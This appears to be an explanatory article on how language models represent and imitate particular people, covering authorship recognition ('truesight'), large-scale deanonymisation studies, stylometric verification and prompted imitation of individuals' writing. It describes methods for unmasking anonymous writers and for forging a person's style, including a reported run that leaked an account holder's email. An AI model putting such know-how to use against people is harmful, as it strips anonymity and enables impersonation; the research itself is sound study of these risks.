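# How closely language models internally model the specific people they imitate

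## What it means for a language model to model a particular person

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can imitate individual people. A model can sometimes name the author of an unpublished paragraph. From a few samples of someone's writing it can carry on in a similar style, and from a long interview it can fill in a survey roughly as the interviewee would. (Researchers call a model set up for this last job, with extensive data about one real person, a digital twin.)

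Language models can imitate particular people, but how they do it is much less clear. A model may internally represent what the person believes, how she weighs one thing against another, and which of her opinions rest on others. Or it may reproduce her punctuation, her favourite words and the usual views of people her age, which may happen to match her own. The first kind of model could predict her answer to an argument nobody has yet put to her, while the second could only make a good guess based on people like her.

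### Next-word prediction

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write, the program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The text so far is called the context. Conditioning a model on a text means putting that text in its context, so that the probabilities depend on it.

Developers build language models in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust billions of numerical weights until the network's probabilities fit an enormous amount of mostly human writing. This produces a base model, which continues a text with more of the same kind, whether it is a recipe or a quarrel. Further training on dialogues turns the base model into an assistant model, the familiar helpful chatbot. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the chatbot's voice as one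 of the many characters that the network learned to simulate in pre-training. Such a character is usually called a persona, and so is a kind of speaker that a prompt, some examples or further training makes the output fit. Assistant training pulls the output towards one persona, which affects how well a chatbot can play anyone else.

The network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer between the input and the probabilities. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) illustrates them with the phrase "Michael Jordan plays". At "Jordan", the network combines that word with information carried over from "Michael", and later layers add the association, stored in the weights, that this man plays basketball. This makes "basketball" a likely continuation of the phrase. Each of these pieces of information corresponds roughly to a direction in the space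 of activations. Researchers can look for such a direction with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from the activations. They can also test its effect by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations and observing what the model writes. The basketball example already involves a particular person, but only in the minimal sense that the network links a name to a fact.

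### Why prediction rewards inferring the writer

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, makes the standard argument that there should be more than this in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). People have beliefs and desires, from which they form an intention to communicate something, and that intention produces the words they write. A model is trained only on the words. Documents on the internet contradict one another on nearly everything, but a single document is mostly consistent because one person with one set of views wrote it. A model that ignores who is writing therefore fails to use information that would improve its predictions. Andreas gives the example of a sentence that opens by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model needs some way of predicting what else a person with that belief would believe.

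Andreas claims that language models, while predicting text, sometimes infer partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced it, and that these representations then influence the prediction as a writer's state of mind influences her sentences.

Andreas tested the idea on a toy encyclopedia with three types of author. Some believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and some believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. Each article had one author and no byline. Andreas trained a small recurrent network (an older design than today's transformers) on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy on unseen articles. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, it produced that type's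 propositions 89% of the time, so the information about author type also affected what the network wrote.

In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose value predicted, with 92% accuracy, whether a review was favourable. Setting the unit to a high value made the network write favourable reviews, and setting it to a low value made it write unfavourable ones.

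Neither experiment involves a specific individual. The "author" in the encyclopedia is one of three types, and the sentiment unit tracks an attitude that millions of reviewers share. Andreas writes that his cases show narrow slices of a state of mind that are useful for specific tasks, and that a person's full state of mind would not fit in the few thousand tokens of context that models could take in in 2022. Context windows have since grown, and Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model from 2026, accepts 262,144 tokens.

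### Writers as a mixture

Andreas's argument has a compact mathematical form. Suppose a text could have come from any of several writers. Then the probability of the next word is a weighted sum over them:

$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_{\text{writers}} P(\text{writer} \mid \text{text}) \times P(\text{word} \mid \text{writer}, \text{text})$$

The first factor is how likely each writer is to be the author, given the text so far. The second is how likely that writer would be to use the word next.

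For example, if two people, A and B, post equally often on a forum, and A uses "whilst" in 8 of every 100 posts and B in 1 of every 100, then an unsigned post containing "whilst" is A's with probability 8/(8 + 1), or 8/9. If A would write "indeed" as the next word with probability 0.30 and B with probability 0.05, the correct probability of "indeed" is 8/9 × 0.30 + 1/9 × 0.05, or about 0.27. Without the evidence from "whilst", A and B would be equally likely to be the writer, and the probability would be 0.175.

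Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, apply the same formula to base models, but they sum (strictly, integrate) over a speaker's possible states (emotions, beliefs and goals) rather than over named people. When the context contains little information about the speaker, many states remain possible and the model's continuations vary widely. As the context grows, it "binds" the model to a narrower range.

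*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot playing a person as maintaining a "superposition of simulacra", a range of characters compatible with the conversation so far, which each new line narrows. The paper illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without ever settling on an object. If the player asks it to generate the final reveal again, it may name a different object that fits those answers equally well. Shanahan and his co-authors do not mean to imply that the model explicitly represents the characters internally.

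### The same number with no writer in it

They were right to be careful, because a much cruder method can also produce the figure of 0.27. Among the nine posts that contain "whilst", the expected number in which "indeed" follows at the relevant point is 8 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.05 = 2.45, or 0.27 of the total. A table that lists 0.27 as the probability of "indeed" once "whilst" has appeared predicts exactly as well as the calculation with A and B, yet it contains neither A nor B. The mixture formula is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any predictor that gives the right probabilities, however it computes them.

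Statisticians routinely face this choice of description. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a scene set in a bar. One can treat the word "bar" as influencing words much later in the document, or assume a hidden context that shifts the probabilities of both "bar" and those later words.

The two accounts give different predictions as evidence accumulates. If a second post by the same unknown person also contains "whilst", the odds in favour of A rise from 8 to 1 to 64 to 1, and the probability of "indeed" rises to about 0.296. The one-line table still gives 0.27. A bigger table with an entry for two sightings would also give 0.296, but such tables grow quickly. A table covering twenty telltale words, each present or absent, needs more than a million entries, while a running estimate of who is writing needs only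 one number. That is a reason to expect a network with limited capacity to learn the running estimate, though it doesn't show that any network has done so.

Some networks do represent the hidden cause of their data, at least when the cause is simple. The cleanest experiments use a hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states and emits a letter at each move, so an observer must infer the state from the letters. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on such letters and found that the activations encoded the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states. In one process, quite different beliefs about the hidden state lead to the same prediction for the next letter and differ only in their predictions for later ones, yet the network still represented those beliefs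 differently. Distances between its activations closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched distances between next-letter predictions (0.31). A network that did the same for writers would represent A and B differently even at points where both would choose the same word.

Networks that weren't trained on such letters do something similar. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six ordinary open models long strings from 40 hidden machines and recovered the ideal beliefs with probes at R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the belief inside the model with an unrelated one made its predictions much worse. On four representative machines, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a rule that uses only the last four to eleven letters, so the evidence that it tracks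 beliefs comes from the probes and edits rather than its accuracy.

The signal is weaker in natural-looking prose. For *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), Jerpelea had one model write ordinary English while a hidden variable with eight possible values influenced its wording, then trained a small model on the result. A probe on the small model identified the current value correctly 57.7% of the time, against 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the set-up. The figure was still 52% for a comparison model trained on text where the hidden variable changed at random. Most of the success therefore came from recognising each value by its wording, and only a little from having learned how the values follow one another. It may well be easier, similarly, to tell who is speaking than to learn how that person's thoughts connect.

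### Surface, group and person

"The writer" in the formula could stand for three things, which differ in how hard they are to learn and in what they let a model predict.

Surface statistics are regularities in wording, punctuation, topic and format that a program can copy without representing the person behind them. They can be enough to tell authors apart. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the works of each of eight authors. It then identified all eight without error by comparing how well each copy predicted an unseen text. Copies trained only on function words (such as "the", "of" and "but") still picked up patterns particular to their author, though less reliably, even though such words don't reveal the author's convictions.

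Group-level traits are what a person shares with others of the same age, trade, party or online forum. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, add these traits to Andreas's account. Writers fall into clusters with common features, and a model can learn the cluster. In one experiment they invented four writers of arithmetic and set how often each used each symbol correctly. When two writers were reliable throughout and two unreliable throughout, a probe could be used to predict from a small network whether its next answer would be true. The probe had more trouble when each writer was reliable on a different set of symbols, so individual quirks left less of a general trace in the network than shared patterns did.

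Person-specific structure is the stable way in which one person's beliefs, traits and decisions fit together, beyond what her group or the average person would show. For example, a retired nurse who votes for a left-wing party might oppose a vaccine mandate that most of her party supports, because she has distrusted drug manufacturers since a drug went badly wrong on her ward years ago and its manufacturer hid it. Her spelling and stock phrases are surface features. Predicting her view of the mandate from her party and profession, which she shares with many others, would give the wrong answer. Predicting it correctly requires connecting her distrust to what happened on the ward. That connection also suggests how she would answer new questions, such as whether a hospital should accept free equipment from a manufacturer.

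A short description can't specify this third level. Kang and colleagues point out that a list of demographic traits fits a great many people, so two runs from the same list may invent incompatible individuals without either being wrong. They recommend using a long life story instead. They also give a statistical reason why the fine structure should be hard to learn. The frequency of a word is a first-order pattern, and training text contains plenty of evidence for it. The relationship between a person's vocabulary and her description of herself is second-order. The relationship between two such self-descriptions among people who write as she does is third-order, and there are far more combinations to estimate from the same text. Consistent with this, traits correlate more strongly in simulated personality surveys than they do among human respondents.

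### Why training may stop short of the individual

Training rewards a model for its average success over the whole corpus. Someone who wrote twenty forum posts contributes almost nothing to that average, and much of what is predictable in her posts follows from English, the forum and her style. The link between the ward and the mandate might change a handful of words. Weak regularities do seem to take up little of a model's capacity. Jerpelea suggests that the pattern of his planted variable was faint in the activations because most of their capacity goes to ordinary language.

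*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency in the training text strongly predicted whether the model could recall it. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) notes that models often group rarely mentioned people together, which limits how much anyone can reconstruct of their unique details.

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on 995 of the people with the most-viewed pages on English Wikipedia, and the models recognised 93–99% of them. Marks and colleagues write that continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires a model of Barack Obama, but their example is someone with an exceptional amount of text to his name. Even for him, the claim doesn't specify how detailed that model must be. A language model could recognise his name and recall his occupation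 without modelling how he makes decisions.

For everyone else, a long interview in the context might supply the text that pre-training lacked. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that a model trained on sequences from many different sources will necessarily adapt to whichever source it is reading. However, the models that Balcells and colleagues tested needed 5,000 to 10,000 letters before their predictions settled, even though the machines generating the text used only two or three different letters. Those machines, unlike people, were unfamiliar from pre-training. The interview may also leave out the information needed to predict the person's next answer. *Is He Extroverted?* (2026) makes this point about simulated users, arguing that plenty of information about a person does not guarantee the relevant piece. For example,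 if the interviewer never asked the nurse about her ward, the model could wrongly predict her answer to a question about it, even with a full transcript.

### Four tests

An imitation can succeed at any of the three levels, so a good likeness alone is weak evidence of which level is involved. Four tests help to tell the levels apart.

A model of a particular person should predict her answers better than a guess based on the average person would. If most people answer a survey question with a 4 out of 5, a program that always predicts 4 will look accurate for almost everyone. The item mean is the average human answer to a question, and a person's deviation is the difference between her answer and that mean. Only success at predicting deviations shows that a model captures something about her in particular, and some of that success may still come from information about her group.

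Performance should also fall when researchers swap in another person's data. Without this control, it is hard to know whether the personal data had any effect. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that removing people's demographic and personality data had no consistent effect on how faithfully models simulated them, and that GPT-5 mini's simulations came somewhat closer to the human answers without it. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026), a generic demographic profile improved simulated bargaining compared with no profile, so an improvement after adding a description need not reflect the individual it describes. The most demanding swap uses data from a person of the same age, job and politics, because data from someone in another group would show only the effect of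 losing group-level information.

The third test is whether the imitation carries over to a new kind of situation, such as from forum posts to a conversation or from political opinions to choices about money. Word habits tied to one setting tend not to carry over, but group traits may, so this test also needs the average and the swap as comparisons.

Finally, editing the representation should change the behaviour to match. A probe can find information that the network never uses, which is why Andreas made his second claim separately from his first. In a study he cites, Li and colleagues edited a model's representation of a beaker from full to empty, and the model stopped writing instructions to pour it out. In the nurse's case, weakening the representation of her distrust of manufacturers should change her answers on both the mandate and the free equipment, but leave her spelling and her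 vote unchanged. This test requires access to a model's internals, which companies seldom give outsiders for their strongest systems. A successful edit also isn't enough to show that a model represents a particular person, since editing the sentiment unit in the Amazon model has the expected effect even though that unit represents no one in particular.

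## Recognising who wrote a text

Language models can sometimes name the writer of a text, which is the plainest sign that they infer something about writers. By 2024 a pseudonymous researcher called Janus had shown that GPT-4's base model could recognise Gwern Branwen, an essayist who has published an enormous amount online. Given a 300-word comment, the model assigned a probability of 92% to his name. Branwen got the same result by pasting in one of his new comments, adding a date and the word "Author:", and letting the model predict the byline as it would any other text.

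People who experiment with such models call this ability truesight. The term also covers guesses about a writer's age, nationality or circumstances. (Stylometry, the measurement of writing habits to identify authors, is much older than language models.)

Hardly anyone has published as much as Branwen, and a model can at best place a writer it has never encountered in a group. In early 2024, researchers at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tested how well GPT-3.5-turbo does this. They gave it essays from people's 2012 OkCupid dating profiles, about 300 words per person, and recorded the probability it gave to each possible answer to questions such as whether the author was male or female. The model got gender right 86% of the time. Its probabilities for ethnicity and college education were much closer to the truth than a baseline that used only each group's share of the population,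 but its probabilities for sexual orientation and for whether the writer was over 30 were no better than the baseline. The model might have seen the profiles in training, so the researchers also tested it on student essays written too recently to be in its training data, and it still got gender right about 80% of the time.

### Piper's tests of Claude Opus 4.7

The journalist Kelsey Piper made the ability widely known in April 2026 with an article in The Argument, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. She tests each new model by pasting in passages from her unpublished drafts and asking who wrote them, and Claude Opus 4.7 named her every time.

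| Unpublished text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of a column on political television (125 words) | Piper | Matthew Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel (about 500 words) | Piper | K.J. Parker | not reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | not reported |

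The column resembles Piper's published work, which greatly reduces the number of plausible authors. Recognising her from the film review is more surprising, because she had never published one. A week earlier, the previous version, Claude Opus 4.6, had firmly attributed the review to the critic Elizabeth Sandifer. The college essay describes a debating round, and Piper points out that she has written about her time in competitive debate, which the model could have used as a clue.

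She also checked whether the chatbot was identifying her from her account information. She had switched off its memory and used its incognito mode. A friend got the same answer on his own computer, and she got it again through the API, which gives access to the model without the chat application. One reader who tried to repeat the test kept getting names from a list of favourite writers in the reader's account settings. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly answered "Kelsey Piper".

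Opus 4.7 could not identify friends of Piper's who publish little under their own names, but its wrong guesses were close. When given messages that one friend had posted in a Discord channel, it named two other people in that channel, Piper and another close friend with an online presence. It named other mutual friends when given further passages, and it mistook a second friend for yet another mutual friend. Piper thinks this happens because people pick up habits of style from their subculture. If she is right, the model placed each writer in a small social circle and then named someone in that circle it had learned about. It would still be relying on information about a group, though one far narrower than a gender or an age bracket.

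Another of Piper's readers suggested that the request to guess an author was itself a clue. Piper had asked earlier models to guess authors, and if Opus 4.7's training data included those exchanges, such a request might make the model more likely to name her or her friends. That could explain some of her results, but not the model's success with other people.

### Replications and failures

Others did get models to recognise their writing, though less reliably. According to FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), Claude named the columnist Megan McArdle from 1,132 words of her unpublished science fiction novel. It needed fewer words of the eulogy she gave for her mother, even after she removed some of the most specific biographical details. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Tom Chivers succeeded with a passage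 from his 2019 book, but this is a weaker test because the model may have been trained on the book. Another prolific blogger found that Opus 4.7, ChatGPT and Gemini all recognised three unpublished pieces, but none recognised any of four college application drafts from 2003. One user who had four successes and four failures thought the successes came from familiar topics rather than style.

In Järviniemi's *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, the model named him as the author about half the time from two short messages translated from Finnish. Translation should remove most habits of wording. However, one message mentioned a list of about 20 Finns and both were about testing language models, so there were few likely authors.

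Opus 4.8 seemed worse at recognising writers than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a forum post by a minor blogger whom Opus 4.7 had recognised, reports that Opus 4.8 refused much more often and never guessed correctly. A better-known writer got mixed results. Opus 4.8 recognised the writer from 500 words of a forthcoming post, but on another piece it guessed only after four rounds of persuasion, and its first twenty names didn't include the writer. Some readers suspected that Anthropic had trained Opus 4.8 not to name writers it could recognise. Others thought the model was less capable in general, because it had also scored lower on an unrelated benchmark.

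A model may have information about who wrote a text even if it refuses to answer or answers wrongly. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of German texts. Probes on the models' activations separated the two kinds well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Assistant training made the answers less accurate on average. Identifying a particular writer is a different task, but the same gap between activations and answers could occur there too.

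### A systematic test

*Truesight*, a benchmark proposal, calls most of the evidence anecdotal and says a proper test should control for names and places in the text, distinctive formatting, and passages the model memorised in training. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, December 2026) controls for memorisation by using 18,677 texts that either had never been public or had appeared after the models' training data ended. Each model had to name the author from a single text, without web access, writing samples or a list of candidates.

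The largest set consisted of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55.5% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 for 48.8%, Gemini 4 Argon for 37.7%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3% and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5.4%. Guessing at random from the conference's public list of reviewers would succeed less than once in 3,000 attempts. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 that list, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. It also gave the correct username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. When its stated confidence was 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time.

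Success depended mostly on how familiar the model was with the writer. Desai and colleagues gave each model only a person's name and asked it to rate its familiarity with them from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3, and none by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it recognised 69% of comments from users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% from users with none. Letting the model reason for longer raised its accuracy from 8% to 38% on accounts it knew a little, but made almost no difference on those it knew very well (88% and 89%). The model therefore seems to recognise writers by recalling people already stored in its weights, which would explain why Opus 4.7 failed to identify Piper's less public friends.

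Results also depended on how the model was accessed. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and for 14 through the API. In an early run, Claude Code also quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written. Both failures and successes in a consumer product are therefore hard to interpret, including those of Opus 4.8.

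### Wording, subject matter and biography

In a set of 1,559 public reviews, Fable 5.2 identified 80% of the reviewers who cited their own papers and 17% of the others. Subject matter can be almost as revealing. For each of 34 recent papers on language processing, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only five keywords and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. This rose to 53% when it was given the title and abstract, and to 76% when it was given the full text and asked who wrote it. Style may explain part of the rise from 53% to 76%, but a full paper also contains more subject matter than its abstract.

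Changing a text's wording while keeping its content is a better way to separate the two. Desai and colleagues did this by having Gemini rewrite the texts to make the author's style less identifiable. Accuracy on a set of private peer reviews fell from about 41% to about 15%, so most of those successes had depended on wording. On Reddit comments, Opus 5.5 fell from 16.8% to 10.4%. On papers it fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%, which suggests that it had recognised their authors almost entirely by what they wrote about. Of 34 stories by very familiar authors, it correctly attributed 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 over two rewrites.

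Biographical facts can identify people with very little help from writing style. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took descriptions of 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, removed names and links, and gave them to a model that could search the web. The model correctly identified 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. In a second experiment, they matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At a threshold where 99% of its answers were right, their system found 45.1% of the people, compared with 0.1% for an older method that doesn't use language models.

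That system could make little use of style, because its matching started from a language model's summaries of facts in each person's posts, such as jobs, schools and interests. Lermen and colleagues call content the "primary signal". When they kept only people's opinions of films and tried to match Reddit users across film forums, the system found 2.8% of them at the same threshold, though it did much better on people who discussed many of the same films in both places. Matching people by their jobs, schools or opinions of films doesn't require a model of how they think.

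### Attribution by log-probability

Researchers can also test wording by measuring how well a language model predicts it. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, begin by having a model rewrite the disputed text *t* in a neutral style, which gives a version *N(t)* with roughly the same content. They do the same to a sample *s* by a candidate author. A second model then receives the sample in both forms, as an example of how to turn neutral prose into that author's prose, followed by the neutral version of the disputed text. The score is the logarithm of the probability that it gives to the actual wording:

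$$\text{score}(t \mid s) = \log P\big(t \mid N(t),\, s,\, N(s)\big)$$

The predicted author is the candidate whose samples produce the highest average score. Small advantages on each word multiply, which helps to explain how a passage as short as Piper's could be enough. If A's sample makes each word of a 100-word text 5% more probable than B's sample does, the whole text becomes 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, times as probable.

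On three collections of fiction, the method chose the right author 71%, 70% and 89% of the time with a model of 8 billion weights. With the weakest model, which had 1 billion, it did so 33%, 46% and 70% of the time. On company emails it was right only 21–24% of the time, and larger models did no better. Miralles-González and colleagues also tested authorship verification, deciding whether two texts have the same author. They measured this with F1, a score lowered by both missed and false matches. Their best version scored 78% and 84% on two sets of Reddit posts that did not control for topic, and 68–69% on the hardest sets that did. The method is designed to cancel out content, but the higher scores without topic control suggest that it still benefits from content.

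This method needs only a sample of an author's writing, so unlike Opus 4.7, it works on authors who are completely unknown. It also does not involve judging what the author believes.

### Authorship signals inside text encoders

An encoder is a network that turns a passage into numbers for comparison instead of continuing it. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) studies copies of one encoder trained to judge whether the same team of academics wrote two passages. One copy averages the numbers for all the tokens in a passage before comparing it with another, while a second compares the passages token by token. The second puts a matching passage among its top 20 candidates 48.5% of the time, against 12.1% for the first.

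Probes for word length, punctuation and the frequency of common words like "the" did equally well on both copies at every layer, and on a third encoder not trained to recognise authors. This suggests that the better copy had not learned more about style. To see where the copies used such information, Kulumba and colleagues fed in a passage by the wrong team and replaced its activations at one layer with those from a passage by the right team. This reliably restored the correct ranking from layer 10 onwards in the averaging copy, but only from layer 16 of 23 in the other. The information was available at every layer, and where each copy began to use it depended on how it had to give its answer.

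These encoders are small, and the experiment traced only 148 sets of passages, but it gives a concrete example of why success with a probe is not enough. None of the habits measured concern what an author thinks.

### From a name to a model of the person

Recognising someone and predicting them are separate factors in the mixture formula. In the forum example, a single "whilst" was strong evidence that A was the writer but gave no information about A's politics. A model that has read thousands of someone's posts can match a new one to a stored pattern of wording and topics and retrieve the name attached to it, without simulating the person.

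The stored pattern supports more than naming an author. Given only a username and a forum, Opus 5.5 could write in the style of some Reddit users it recognised. The imitations were good enough for it to attribute them to those users itself, though shared surface habits might explain those attributions.

In one anecdote that goes further, a user gave GPT-4's base model a personal text in the form of a blog post, and one of its continuations was a second post listing ideas the author endorsed. Several were unusual beliefs that the user held but did not think the text had revealed. The list also included beliefs the user didn't hold and omitted the user's main interest at the time. The user had requested several continuations and reported the striking one. The model could also have produced such a list by identifying only the writer's subculture, where beliefs that are rare in the general population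 may be common.

Asking a model how it recognised someone doesn't establish how it did so. Claude justified naming Piper as the film reviewer by saying that effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible) famously love *To Be or Not to Be*, a claim she doubts. ChatGPT told her that her college essay was clearly by someone who would grow up to explain complex policy ideas. Piper concluded that the models invent such reasons afterwards.

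Newer models give more accurate reasons. Desai and colleagues extracted factual claims from four models' explanations for 2,000 of the ICML reviews, and an automated web search supported 95.9% of the 5,414 claims it assessed. Fable 5.2's explanations also tended to mention technical reasoning and earlier work when it was right, and the general layout of the review when it was wrong. But a true statement can still be a rationalisation, since a reviewer may work on the topic the model mentions even if the model identified her by her use of commas. The rewriting experiment is better evidence because it changes the text and measures the effect on the model's answer.

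### A proposal to measure author knowledge in bits

Branwen has proposed a more direct measurement in *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* (2025). He argues that questioning a model gives only a lower bound on what it has inferred about an author, since it may be unable to state the rest or may refuse to. The model's activations must contain that information, but they are hard to read because each number helps represent many things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. The few active entries are easier to interpret. For example, one might respond to mentions of San Francisco, and Branwen hopes that another would respond to signs that the author is 25 years old.

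His idea is to run many texts by one author through the model, on different topics, and keep the entries that stay active throughout. These serve as the model's representation of the author. Researchers could then force the model to use author X's entries while it predicts a text by author Y, and measure how much worse its predictions become. For a text of *n* characters, the loss is:

$$\frac{1}{n}\log_2 \frac{P(\text{Y's text})}{P(\text{Y's text} \mid \text{X's entries})}\ \text{bits per character}$$

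Branwen gives 0.01 bits per character as an example of a possible result. Over a 1,000-character comment, that would add up to 10 bits, so knowing the right author would make the comment about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as probable. A fair test would also have to force Y's own entries on the model, because changing activations can worsen predictions whoever the author is.

The next step would be to tell the model Y's age, sex, location and name in words, and see how much of the loss this removes. Branwen expects it to remove most of the loss, and puts the rest down to tens of thousands of subtler attributes. This is a swap control that also tries to subtract what Y's demographic group explains. Leaving out the name would serve that purpose better, since a famous name brings back everything the model knows about its owner. The remaining loss would still reflect punctuation habits as well as any person-specific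 structure, so a large number of bits would not by itself show that the model understood how Y thinks.

Branwen's 'truesight (stylometry)' directory, which includes work from 2026, lists the proposal and many demonstrations of the ability, but none of the titles there indicates that anyone has made the measurement.

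## Imitating a person's writing style

A model can recognise Kelsey Piper's prose just by matching a passage to a pattern it has already stored. Imitating her is harder because the model has to get every word roughly right, including the many that no reader would think of as typical of her. If a person has published little, the model must also pick up the pattern from a few samples in its prompt. Chatbots can produce plausible imitations from such samples, but good authorship tests reject nearly all of them.

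### How stylometry compares two texts

People choose their subjects deliberately but pay little attention to how often they write "but" or "which". Such function words turn up whatever the topic, so their frequencies allow a comparison between, say, a work email and a restaurant review. A classic measure called Burrows' Delta uses the commonest words in a collection of texts, often several hundred of them. It converts a text's rate for each word into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the collection's average. Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of two texts:

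$$\Delta(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_i(X)-z_i(Y)\right|$$

Suppose that either A or B wrote a disputed letter, and that we count three words (the rates are per 1,000 words):

| Word | Average rate | Standard deviation | Letter | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| but | 5 | 1 | 6.5 | 7 | 4 |
| which | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 4 |
| very | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The letter's z-scores are 1.5, −0.5 and 1. A's are 2, −1 and 1, so the Delta between A and the letter is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 0.33. B's are −1, 1 and 0, which gives (2.5 + 1.5 + 1)/3, or 1.67. The letter is much closer to A's writing than to B's.

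Even if neither of them wrote it, A would still be the closer match. A verifier must therefore test whether the match with A is close enough, and its developers calibrate it on pairs of texts whose authors they know. If distances around 0.33 are eight times as common among pairs by the same person as among pairs by different people, the likelihood ratio is 8. Forensic linguists usually report the logarithm of this ratio, which is positive when the evidence favours a single author and negative when it favours two.

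Some verifiers instead compare sequences of characters, which also reflect spelling, punctuation and stock phrases. One method lists every run of nine characters in each text, such as "to be hon" from "to be honest", and calculates what share of the shorter list also appears in the longer one.

Newer verifiers use a style embedding, a list of numbers that an encoder computes from a text. LUAR, a widely used encoder, was trained on Reddit posts to give similar lists to texts by the same person. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, calibrated LUAR on Amazon reviews by 2,144 people. Reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, reviews by different people were 0.371 apart, and a threshold of 0.265 separated the two groups best. A forged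 review at a distance of 0.30 would be closer to the victim's writing than the average stranger's review, but the verifier would still reject it because 0.30 is above the threshold.

Verifiers can mistake a shared topic for a shared author. Researchers sometimes prevent this by masking content words, so that "my sister bought a cheap kettle" becomes "my NOUN VERB a ADJECTIVE NOUN".

### Prompted imitations of ordinary people

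Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, on 400 people who wrote news articles, work emails, Reddit posts or blogs. A model received five samples of someone's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and had to write that text in the person's style. Two verifiers that the researchers had trained on the same kinds of writing then compared the result with the original. Four of the models also wrote from the summary alone, without any samples. For these four, the verifiers judged the following shares to be by the person:

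| Genre | No samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| Work emails | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| Reddit posts | 49–57% | 56–66% |
| Blogs | 8–10% | 17–21% |

The high scores for news and emails are misleading. The verifiers accepted over 90% of the news articles that a model wrote with no samples to imitate, probably because the summary supplied the right subject matter and news has a standard form. The gain from adding samples measures imitation better. It was 2–4 percentage points for news, about 11 for emails, 6–13 for Reddit and 7–11 for blogs.

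In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) took one source text from each of three collections (emails by employees of the energy company Enron, text messages and tweets) and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in the style of other people in the same collection. Because the content was the same for every target, only the wording could make a rewrite resemble one person more than another.

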